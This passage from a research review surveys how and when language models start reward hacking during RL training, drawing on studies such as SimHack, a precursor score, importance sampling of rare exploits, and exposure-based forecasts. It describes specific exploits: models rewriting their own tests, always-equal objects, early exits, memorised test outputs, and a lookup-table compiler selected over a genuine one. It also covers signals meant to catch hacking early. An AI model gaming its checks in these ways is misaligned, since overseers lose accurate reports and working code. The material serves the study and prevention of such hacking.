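The researchers recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters, covering 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the initial model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. In most runs the model could write its own test function, the loophole that Wu and Tang also studied.

The main test uses a small part of these data. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe, then predicted the onset for the 4B model under eight recipes. As a baseline, they split the ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. They averaged the errors over 100 such splits:

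| Recipe for the 4B model | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems with most initial hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems with most initial hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
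| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that hacking never reached 50%. In such runs the researchers record the last step as the onset, so any method that predicts no onset has zero error. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

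The simulator predicts real runs better than other real runs do because onsets vary a lot between runs of the same recipe, which makes the median of five a noisy estimate. The simulator generates 100 runs per recipe, so its forecast has little of this noise, while the baseline compares two noisy medians. A forecast exactly halfway between those two medians would have half the baseline's error, or 11.8%, almost the same as the simulator's. So the simulator places the onset near the middle of the real runs, but with enough real runs the baseline would match it.

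An engineer may care more about when the earliest runs begin to hack. The researchers also predicted the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached the onset, and penalized forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as those that were too early. The simulator's forecasts were only slightly better than those from the five real runs, with a loss of 0.079 against 0.083.

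Simulation takes little compute once the reference runs exist. Those ten runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the 4B model takes about 49. But the researchers also sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems to estimate the 4B model's starting state. This is about a million answers, 20 times as many as an average run of that model generates. Generating an answer takes less compute than training on it, and researchers can reuse the estimate for every recipe for that model, so the method saves compute mainly when an engineer wants to compare many recipes.

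### Delaying the onset by reordering problems

One such comparison tested whether the order of the training problems could delay hacking. The researchers designed orders by hand, chose the four that did best in simulation, and trained the 4B model on them. The onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The share of correct answers before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

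The simulator may account for only part of the gain, because the researchers report no training runs with the designs it rejected. If those designs would have delayed hacking just as much, the gain came from the human designs rather than the simulator. The abstract describes the result as longer training "without hacking", but the onset is the point where half of the answers are hacks, so hacking may be widespread well before then.

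The fitted influences also identify the problems from which a hack is most likely to spread to others. In a second environment, the prompt shows example tests and the model can store their outputs. One answer to a top problem there returned memorized results for three inputs and zero for everything else. Removing such problems might delay hacking, but *SimHack* reports no results from a run without them.

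The method requires the planned run to use the same pool of problems as the reference runs, because it learns separate numbers for each problem. It also needs a program that recognizes the hacks. An unknown exploit would count as "something else", which has no influence in the simulation. The small model must also be able to carry out the exploit. If only the 4B model could do so, as in the capability thresholds that Pan and colleagues described, the reference runs would not contain the exploit and the simulator would predict no onset.

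### Asking the model about exploits

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for a sign of hacking in the model being trained. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition problems with three loopholes. The model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program early, or add a file that changes how the tests run. They count a program as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the exploitable tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

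At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked three questions about each: whether it solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there is a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of the hacks in this set for which all three answers receive at least a 4. (The paper's own name for the underlying ability, PRIME, has nothing to do with the company Prime Intellect.)

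| Signal | Step at which it passed its threshold |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicts what the tests accept | 47 |
| Describes an exploit | 103 |
| Precursor score above 35% | 124 |
| Hack rate of at least 25%, twice in a row | 164 |

The precursor score passed its threshold 40 steps before the hack rate did. The lead depends on the thresholds, but Beigi and colleagues report that the score also crossed first at nearby values. Reading the model's reasoning during training would have revealed less, because about a third of the exploit descriptions that the questions elicited did not appear in it.

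To find out whether the score adds anything to the current hack rate, they grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures. The average hack rates 20 steps later were:

| Precursor score | Current hack rate below 5% | 5% to 15% | 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high precursor score later hacked more than checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time. This is the strongest evidence for the score, but the step number, a simpler predictor, could also explain it. Two checkpoints with hack rates below 5% might come from steps 20 and 130, and the later one would have a higher score and be closer to the onset simply because it is later in training. Comparing checkpoints from the same step of different runs would settle this.

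The lead is also less useful than it looks. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100 and then fell, so an engineer who ran those tests would have seen trouble before the precursor score passed 35%. Using the score also requires the complete tests, because they are needed to assemble the fixed set of hacks.

### A precursor or a general skill

The questions might only measure how well the model reads code. Each one shows the model a finished program, and two of them mention a limited test that the program might exploit. A good programmer who had never hacked anything could explain why an object that compares equal to everything passes such a test. The correctness rating is also higher for clear, well-argued verdicts, whether or not they are right, so the rise at step 27 may partly reflect more decisive answers.

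Some results suggest more than general skill. Like Wu and Tang, Beigi and colleagues computed directions in the model's hidden states, here by comparing cases with high and low ratings just before the model answered. These directions distinguished high from low ratings with AUROCs of 85% to 90% in new cases, and 81% to 86% on kinds of exploit not used to compute them. Directions for coding success did worse. Removing the three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on coding tasks with no tests to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing the direction for coding success lowered that accuracy to 44%.

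Removing the three directions did not, however, turn hacks into honest solutions. Ordinary failures increased, and fewer programs passed the exploitable tests and were partly correct. The directions therefore seem to matter for passing the tests in general, whether honestly or by hacking.

The hidden states also gave slightly earlier signals than the answers, at steps 22, 43 and 96 instead of 27, 47 and 103. But Beigi and colleagues computed the directions at step 200, when the model was already hacking, so an engineer would need one complete run with hacking before using those directions to warn of hacking in later runs.

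The score measures a model's ability to hack, not its intention to do so, as experiments with changed rewards show. From step 180, Beigi and colleagues continued training copies of the model on different rewards. When they rewarded passing the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the precursor score stayed above 70%. An alarm based on the score would have kept sounding even though the model had almost stopped hacking. But when they restored the exploitable tests 80 steps later, the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run. A model with a high score may therefore be safe only while its reward can't be exploited.

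With random rewards, the score fell back to about 15%. This may mean that the model unlearned something specific to exploitable tests, but random rewards can also damage a model's general ability to answer questions. A better control would be a model trained on secure tests from the start. If its score rose as much, coding practice would explain the rise, but the paper doesn't report that score.

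The results by model size and type were:

| Model | Precursor score after training | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 78% | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 48% |

Beigi and colleagues see a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they tested no model between those sizes, so a steady increase would look the same. The Llama model had the highest score in their comparison of model families but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, so the same score may indicate danger in one model but not in another. EleutherAI found a similar gap between having an ability and using it when it compared GPT-OSS with Qwen.

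The precursor score also rose about 45 steps before the same model began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Across checkpoints, the score explained 77% of the variation in those answers. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so the 45-step lead is better evidence than the correlation. Both results come from a single training setup.

### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

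Ordinary sampling is a poor way to measure very low hack rates. If a model exploits a loophole in one answer out of a million, an engineer who samples 10,000 answers will almost certainly miss it. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference.

Its method assumes that a reasoning model thinks about an exploit before using it. A second model, the donor, writes the first few words of the reasoning, and the model under study completes the answer. The estimated probability of an exploit on a problem is

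(1/m) Σ E_i × p(y_i)/q(y_i).

Here m is the number of samples and y_i is the opening of sample i. E_i is 1 if the completed answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening has probability p(y_i) under the studied model and q(y_i) under the donor.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the model's answers opens with a plan to bypass the tests, and half of those answers succeed. The probability of an exploit by this route is then 0.0005%. If the donor writes such an opening in 20% of its samples, 100 samples should contain about 20 of these openings and 10 exploits. Each exploit has a weight of 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005, so the estimate is 10 × 0.00005/100 = 0.0005%. Ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 answers to find one exploit.

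The donor's openings must also be plausible for the model under study, or their weights will be tiny. EleutherAI made the donor by fine-tuning a copy of that model on exploits that contained no reasoning, so that its style of reasoning would change little. By average log-probability, the donor's five-word openings were about 440,000 times as likely under the original model as openings written by Claude. They also led to exploits about eight times as often as Claude's did.

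EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B. After its difficulties with reinforcement learning, it used supervised fine-tuning on some kinds of exploit and measured how often the model used others:

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
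| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that step is uncertain because it is based on only two or three exploits in roughly 10,000 answers, but that uncertainty can't explain such a large gap.

The formula is correct on average, but its estimate is usually too low because the donor rarely writes the openings that matter most. In the example, suppose the model also exploits the tests by accident in 0.03% of answers, after ordinary reasoning that the donor almost never produces. A typical set of 100 samples would miss these cases, and the estimate would be about 60 times too low. Occasionally the donor would produce such an opening, and it would get a very large weight. Such weights can also produce estimates above 100%, like those late in training.

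Accidental exploits were common at first. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar shift in their example, where the model mistook an exploit for a solution at step 40 and acknowledged only at step 140 that it did not solve the task. So a model may become able to describe an exploit after its first hacks but before it hacks often, and it may learn to do this partly by being rewarded for hacks it found by accident.

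### Trends in the estimates

A biased estimate can still be useful if it rises when the true rate does. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. By about step 14, the slopes predicted this with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 82% when the openings came from an unrelated donor and 52% when Claude wrote them.

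The test was much easier than a real forecast. Of the 16 cases, six were kinds of exploit that passed 10%. Eight of the other ten came from models fine-tuned on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained to exploit tests from models that were not. Only the remaining two were kinds of exploit that stayed below 10% in the model trained on exploits. The method ranked both correctly, but that could easily be luck. EleutherAI calls the results inconclusive and recommends a test with reinforcement learning.

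For four more complicated kinds of exploit, the estimates were above zero by the first step, while ordinary sampling found no cases until step 25. The method should help most in this situation. But the estimate for these exploits fell from 0.0074% at step 6 to 0.000009% at step 15, so an engineer could have mistaken noise for an improvement.

### What the initial hack rate predicts

The simplest forecast would use only how often the model hacks before training. In Prime Intellect's experiments, rarer planted words took longer to spread. But *SimHack* reports that in coding, a model with a higher initial hack rate can take much longer to reach the onset.

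Prime Intellect's experiment changed the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and training settings the same. The other experiment compared models with different initial hack rates, which may also differ in how well they solve problems honestly and how quickly they learn. Either of these differences can outweigh the difference in hack rate.

They also differ in whether every hack earns extra reward. Every story with the planted word receives the bonus. In the coding environment, the hack rate includes failed attempts, such as a harmful test function that the model's own program doesn't pass. These attempts earn no extra reward, as in Wu and Tang's runs, so a model can have a high initial hack rate but few hacks that training would reinforce.

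No other group appears to have replicated *SimHack* or the precursor score, but a more recent experiment bears directly on this disagreement. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues predict the onset from an exploit's *exposure*, the number of rewarded exploits expected in each training step:

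exposure = answers per step × frequency of the exploit × share that the judge accepts.

With 256 answers per step, an exploit that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that makes up 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The first should therefore spread earlier, even though the second fools the judge more easily.

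The model rarely produced these answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 kinds of them in different amounts. Exploitation then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the one with the highest acceptance rate in six, and the most frequent one in two. Frequency alone is a poor predictor, as in *SimHack*, but it helps when combined with the acceptance rate. That rate is always 100% for planted words, which may be why frequency was enough for them.

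Lyu and colleagues define onset as a lasting rise of at least 5 percentage points. Halving the exposure roughly doubled the time to onset. In the toy model for planted words, halving the exposure delays onset by only 41% under GRPO, but all other answers in that model earn the same reward. Here the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems from the start. The standard deviation of the rewards therefore depended little on a rare exploit, so GRPO reinforced the exploit in proportion to its frequency.

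Lyu and colleagues also made predictions before training. In six runs with only two planted exploits each, they used exposure to predict correctly which exploit would spread first, and the onset fell within the predicted range. All six onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the central forecast. In four other runs, they blocked one exploit and predicted which would spread first instead, and they were right in three.

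### Easy problems and the next exploit

Exposure alone was not enough to cause hacking, since exploitation never took hold on easy problems. The judges accepted over 60% of answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit earned a relative score of only 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that easier problems also slowed hacking in a coding environment and lowered its final rate. Doubling the runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed that rate, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

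This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's result that a planted word spreads quickly when the task is very easy, but a planted word earns a bonus on top of the reward for honest work. An answer that fools a judge or a test earns only what a correct answer earns, so it has little advantage once most honest answers succeed. *SimHack* complicates this, because hacking began earlier when the easiest problems came first than with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

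In a coding testbed called CATCH, Lyu and colleagues also found that both the initial hack rate and the difficulty of earning reward affect the onset. So hack frequency seems to matter in coding too, at least when other conditions are similar.

Exposure can forecast hacking only through exploits an engineer already knows, because measuring it requires checking how often the model produces them and how often the judge accepts them. All the evidence also comes from one small model whose exploits were planted by fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, every exposure was below 0.03, and none of the three runs developed hacking within 300 steps.

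Exposure also predicts only which exploit spreads first. In four of the two-exploit runs, the more frequent exploit spread first, but in three of those four the other exploit had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the replacement more often. Once most answers use the first exploit, its reward becomes the average, and only an exploit that succeeds more often can still spread. An engineer who blocks the predicted exploit may therefore face another that looked harmless before training.

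## What the experiments share, where they differ, and whether the jumps are real

In all the experiments so far, the researchers had some access to the true reward, which an engineer with a real system usually lacks. They varied different factors, however, and used different rules to decide when hacking had begun:

| Experiment | Main factor varied | Source of the true reward | Onset | Course of the change |
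|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators, Pan and colleagues | Network size | Hand-written formula | Marked by eye | Sharp in four pairs, gradual in one |
| Learned rewards, Gao and colleagues | Distance from the starting model | Larger reward model | Peak of the gold score | Gradual |
| LeetCode, Wu and Tang | Training time | Tests the model can't replace | Approximate step numbers | Sharp, after early failed attempts |
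| LeetCode, *SimHack* | Training recipe | Program that recognizes hacks | Half of sampled answers | Rapid, but at different times in different runs |
| Competition problems, Beigi and colleagues | Training time | Complete tests | At least 25% at two consecutive evaluations | Rise over tens of steps |
| Planted words, Prime Intellect | Rarity of the word | Score without the bonus | Half of the answers, lastingly | Slow, then fast |
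| Biased judge, CHERRL | Planted bias | Rubric score | Most frequent result of 12 threshold pairs | Sharp for some biases, gradual for one |

A jump between network sizes, as in the simulators, doesn't imply a jump during training. A large traffic policy might gradually learn to stop cars on the ramp, but a comparison of finished policies would show only that it stops them.

### How thresholds move the onset

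Suppose a model hacks in 0.1% of its answers at the start, and every training step multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.05. The hack rate then rises smoothly, but its onset depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Used by | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of episodes | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Step 62 |
| Rise of 5 percentage points | Lyu and colleagues | Step 82 |
| 25%, twice in a row | Beigi and colleagues | Step 120 |
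| 50% | *SimHack*, Prime Intellect | Step 142 |

The choice of threshold matters less when growth is faster. If each step multiplied the odds by 1.2, the hack rate would pass 2% at step 17 and 50% at step 38. Requiring two consecutive evaluations protects against a single noisy reading, but an engineer who evaluated the model every ten steps could not confirm the 25% onset until step 130.

The threshold also affects claims about early warning. On this curve, the hack rate passes 2% 58 steps before it passes 25%. A signal that precedes a 25% onset by 40 steps, as the precursor score did, could therefore come after a 2% onset.

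A single onset can't show how sudden a change was, because a run that takes 21 steps to go from 2% to 50% and one that takes 80 may pass 50% at the same step. Reporting when each run passes a low and a high threshold would distinguish them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest by giving the range of onsets across its 12 threshold pairs.

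### The argument that sudden jumps are a mirage

Researchers also disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that such jumps mostly come from how researchers score the models.

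Their main example is arithmetic. A model must produce L tokens, and the answer counts only if all of them are correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, and p equals e raised to minus the loss. Here is a case with five tokens, in which the loss halves whenever the model becomes ten times as large:

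| Parameters | Loss per token | One token correct | All five correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the models get larger, but someone who looked only at complete answers would conclude that the two smallest models can't add and that the ability appears at around a billion parameters.

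Small test sets exaggerate the effect. With 200 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.5%, and the smallest model has a 94% chance of getting every question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also name a third cause, testing too few large models.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether such jumps come from the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs changed smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had labeled emergent appeared under just two metrics, both of which give full credit or none.

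### Replies to the argument

Changing the metric does not always remove the threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. But such a threshold need not be a jump, since performance can improve continuously from there.

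The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. Part of their count treats an ability as emergent only if it scores at least 100 on a measure that divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical difference in results between neighboring model sizes. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 85/10 = 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. This objection does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from labels assigned by hand.

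*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric must also reflect whether a model has mastered the task. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from four correct digits out of five. The all-or-nothing metric may be right for that person, even though it makes progress hard to forecast.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and KL divergence, and interprets them as a real reorganization of the model. Because the measures jump together, the jumps are less likely to be an artifact of any one metric. But the measures all describe the same text, so they are not independent.

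### Jumps that depend on the random seed

The strongest reply is that the jumps are real but do not occur at a fixed model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small language models on addition with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to add longer numbers and one of models that had not.

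As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The clusters appeared abruptly, once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. So there was a real minimum capacity, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models after resetting the last layer and continuing training with 80 seeds. When 10% of the data was MMLU questions, the 0.5B models split into two clusters, while all the 1.5B models scored at or above chance.

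This matters for anyone who trains one agent per size. Suppose the chance that a traffic policy learns to stop cars is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for five increasing network sizes. The chance rises steadily, but an experimenter who trains one network of each size has a 57% chance of seeing one clean switch, where every network up to some size merges and every larger one stops. Another experimenter could see an equally clean switch at a different size.

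Averaging over seeds can mislead in the opposite direction. If ten runs each switch abruptly from honest work to hacking, at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, their average hack rate rises steadily even though every run jumped. Researchers therefore need to publish individual runs as well as the average.

### Measuring the behavior itself

In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that finding suitable order parameters takes intuition and prior knowledge. It therefore adapts statistical methods from physics to automatically search for transitions in a model's outputs.

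For reward hacking, a suitable order parameter is often obvious once someone has seen the hack. In the traffic simulator, it could be the share of self-driving cars that never leave the ramp. If, in most seeds, this share rose from near zero to near one between two similar network sizes, the claim of a qualitative change would be much stronger. A statistical search for sudden changes in outputs could help before anyone knows the hack, but such a change may also be an improvement.

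### Which of the reported jumps could be artifacts

The true reward in the simulators is an average of exact scores, not the share of rollouts that pass a test, so it avoids the main problem that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. However, a continuous reward can still change sharply when behavior changes gradually. A car needs 75 seconds to cover a 300-meter ramp at 4 meters per second, 100 seconds at 3, 150 at 2 and 300 at 1. If a policy slowed its cars in equal steps, each step would add more time to the commute than the one before.

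A logarithmic horizontal axis can also make a steady decline look like a sudden drop. Suppose the true reward falls by 1 for every 10,000 parameters added to a network. It then falls by 0.9 between 1,000 and 10,000 parameters and by 9 between 10,000 and 100,000. A logarithmic axis is the natural choice when sizes differ by a factor of 100 or more, but it spaces these three networks evenly, so most of the decline appears in the last interval. Training more networks between the last two sizes would fill in the curve, but it would still look steep on this axis.

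The location of some of the thresholds that Pan and colleagues report could also be due to chance, since the number of random seeds is unknown. The best evidence that the jumps are not an artifact is that, in the traffic experiment, cars controlled by small networks merged and cars controlled by large ones did not. That difference in behavior is qualitative, so it doesn't depend on the choice of axis or metric.

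The smooth curves from learned rewards average over many questions, so they don't rule out abrupt changes in the answers to particular ones.

The coding experiments are closest to the arithmetic example, because a hack that gets one detail wrong gets no reward. In Wu and Tang's LeetCode runs, counting attempted hacks instead of successful ones gives a different curve. But the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the sudden rise in successful hacks. In the arithmetic example, researchers choose the metric after training, so it has no effect on the model. In the coding runs, passing all the tests is part of the reward, so training reinforces only complete successes, and the sharp cutoff changes what the model learns.

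The precursor score is more open to the criticism, because it counts a program only if the model's answers to all three questions receive at least a 4. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of passing, the score would be 12.5%. At 80% it would be 51%, and at 90% it would be 73%. Steady progress on the separate questions could therefore make the score rise steeply, and could account for part of the apparent threshold between the 1.5B and 7B models. Beigi and colleagues also count a program as a hack only if it passes less than 10% of the complete tests. If exploiting programs went from passing 12% of these tests to passing 8%, the hack rate would jump even though the programs had changed little.

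The frequency of a planted word involves no hidden cutoff, so its rapid rise is real. The rise is continuous, though, as in the toy model of takeoff.

### Rare behavior that spreads and strategies that switch

Two mechanisms can thus produce a steep curve. In language model training, a hack that was rare at the start can spread quickly but continuously. An engineer could in principle predict the rise by plotting the logarithm of the hack's odds, which follows a straight line if the odds grow by a constant factor. In practice, ordinary samples are often too small to measure the hack's rate while it is still very low.

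Alternatively, the best way to earn the proxy reward can change from one strategy to another. Suppose a traffic policy can either merge the cars or stop them on the ramp. As its capability c increases, merging earns a proxy reward of 20 + 0.2c and an equal true reward, while stopping earns a proxy reward of 18 + 0.6c and a true reward of 5:

| Capability | Proxy if cars merge | Proxy if cars stop | Best proxy | True reward of the best policy |
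|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 5.0 |

The strategies earn the same proxy reward at a capability of 5. Between 4.99 and 5.01, the best proxy reward rises by less than 0.01, while the true reward falls by 16. Finer measurements would not smooth out this jump. The proxy reward shows only a weak sign of the jump, which is that it begins to rise three times as fast.

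The best proxy reward must change continuously here, because it is the larger of two quantities that each change continuously. The true reward can jump at the crossing point, because two strategies with equal proxy rewards can have different true rewards. Near that point, the strategies' proxy rewards are almost equal, so training runs with different seeds may end up with different strategies. This would produce two clusters like those in the addition experiments.

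A leap in the proxy reward would instead suggest that training had missed a strategy that already scored higher at lower capabilities. For example, if training had missed the stopping strategy until the capability reached 8, the proxy would leap from 21.6 to 22.8 once a policy found it. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy rose rapidly at their transitions, so their smaller networks may have missed such a strategy, although widely spaced network sizes could also make a faster rise look like a leap.

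*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of such a discovery. It gave coding agents a set of visible tests and evaluated their programs on hidden ones. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex worked within a search program that kept the versions that scored best on the visible tests. One version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it.

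An engineer can check for a coming switch without waiting for an agent to find the new strategy, but only if someone has already thought of that strategy. In the traffic example, the engineer would write a policy that stops the cars and compare its proxy reward with that of the trained policy. The difference shrinks from 2 to 1.2 to 0.4 before the switch, so the engineer could extrapolate it to predict the switch.

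### Whether more capable models hack more

In the simulators, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Three later studies of language models seem to show the opposite.

SpecBench contains 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The benchmark measures hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. This difference was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, but the strongest models still had a gap.

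However, nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden pass rate. The result therefore mostly shows that stronger models write better programs. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such a program fails to meet the true goal, but it may not use a new strategy for exploiting the tests. The study also trained no models, so it can't show how hacking develops under optimization.

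Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, did train models of different sizes. Their Qwen3-VL models had to look at an image and a question and decide whether to answer or to refuse because of a safety risk. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. Another also looked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which responses were hacks:

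| Model size | Hack rate, form only | Hack rate, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With the form-only reward, most of the drop in the hack rate came between 2B and 8B, and the 32B model hacked almost as often as the 8B one. The reward was still unsafe at 32B, because training made the model's responses worse than the starting model's in 54.9% of comparisons.

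The benefit of scale also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for any other response. With DAPO, the hack rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. It stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO. The models and the judge all come from the same family, and human raters might have classified the responses differently.

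The third study, *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), trained a model of the same name to write kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to a reference program, and an incorrect kernel earned nothing. In early experiments, a 7B model often copied the reference program or called it from its own code.

A copy that runs as fast as the reference earns 1.3 points, while a genuine kernel that runs at half the speed earns 0.8. Baronio and colleagues suggest that the 7B model produced so few correct kernels that its hacks were probably the only answers with a positive reward. GRPO then reinforced them strongly. They switched to a 32B model, but it also avoided the work by rewriting only the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to the existing library. They then added stricter checks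 that gave such answers zero reward. They report no hack rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger model and how much from the checks.

### Why the results can differ

These findings are compatible if capability improves both honest work and the ability to exploit the reward. Suppose that an honest solution and a successful exploit earn the same reward, and that models succeed at the following rates:

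| Model | Honest work | Easy exploit | Difficult exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Medium | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| Strong | 90% | 95% | 98% |

The easy exploit beats honest work by 85 percentage points for the weak model, 45 for the medium one and 5 for the strong one, so a study of that exploit would find that scale reduces hacking. The difficult exploit is worse than honest work for the weak and medium models but 8 points better for the strong one, so a study of it would find that hacking appears only at the largest size. Copying a reference program is an easy exploit, and it fits the pattern in the kernel experiments.

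The simulators also differ from the coding tasks in whether honest work can earn the highest possible proxy reward. A correct program can do so by passing every test, but in traffic with the velocity proxy, a policy that merges the cars earns less proxy reward than one that stops them, however skillfully it merges. With a proxy like that, a better optimizer will tend to move away from the behavior people want. The multimodal results fit this account less well, because the form-only reward favored refusals, yet larger models still hacked less often.

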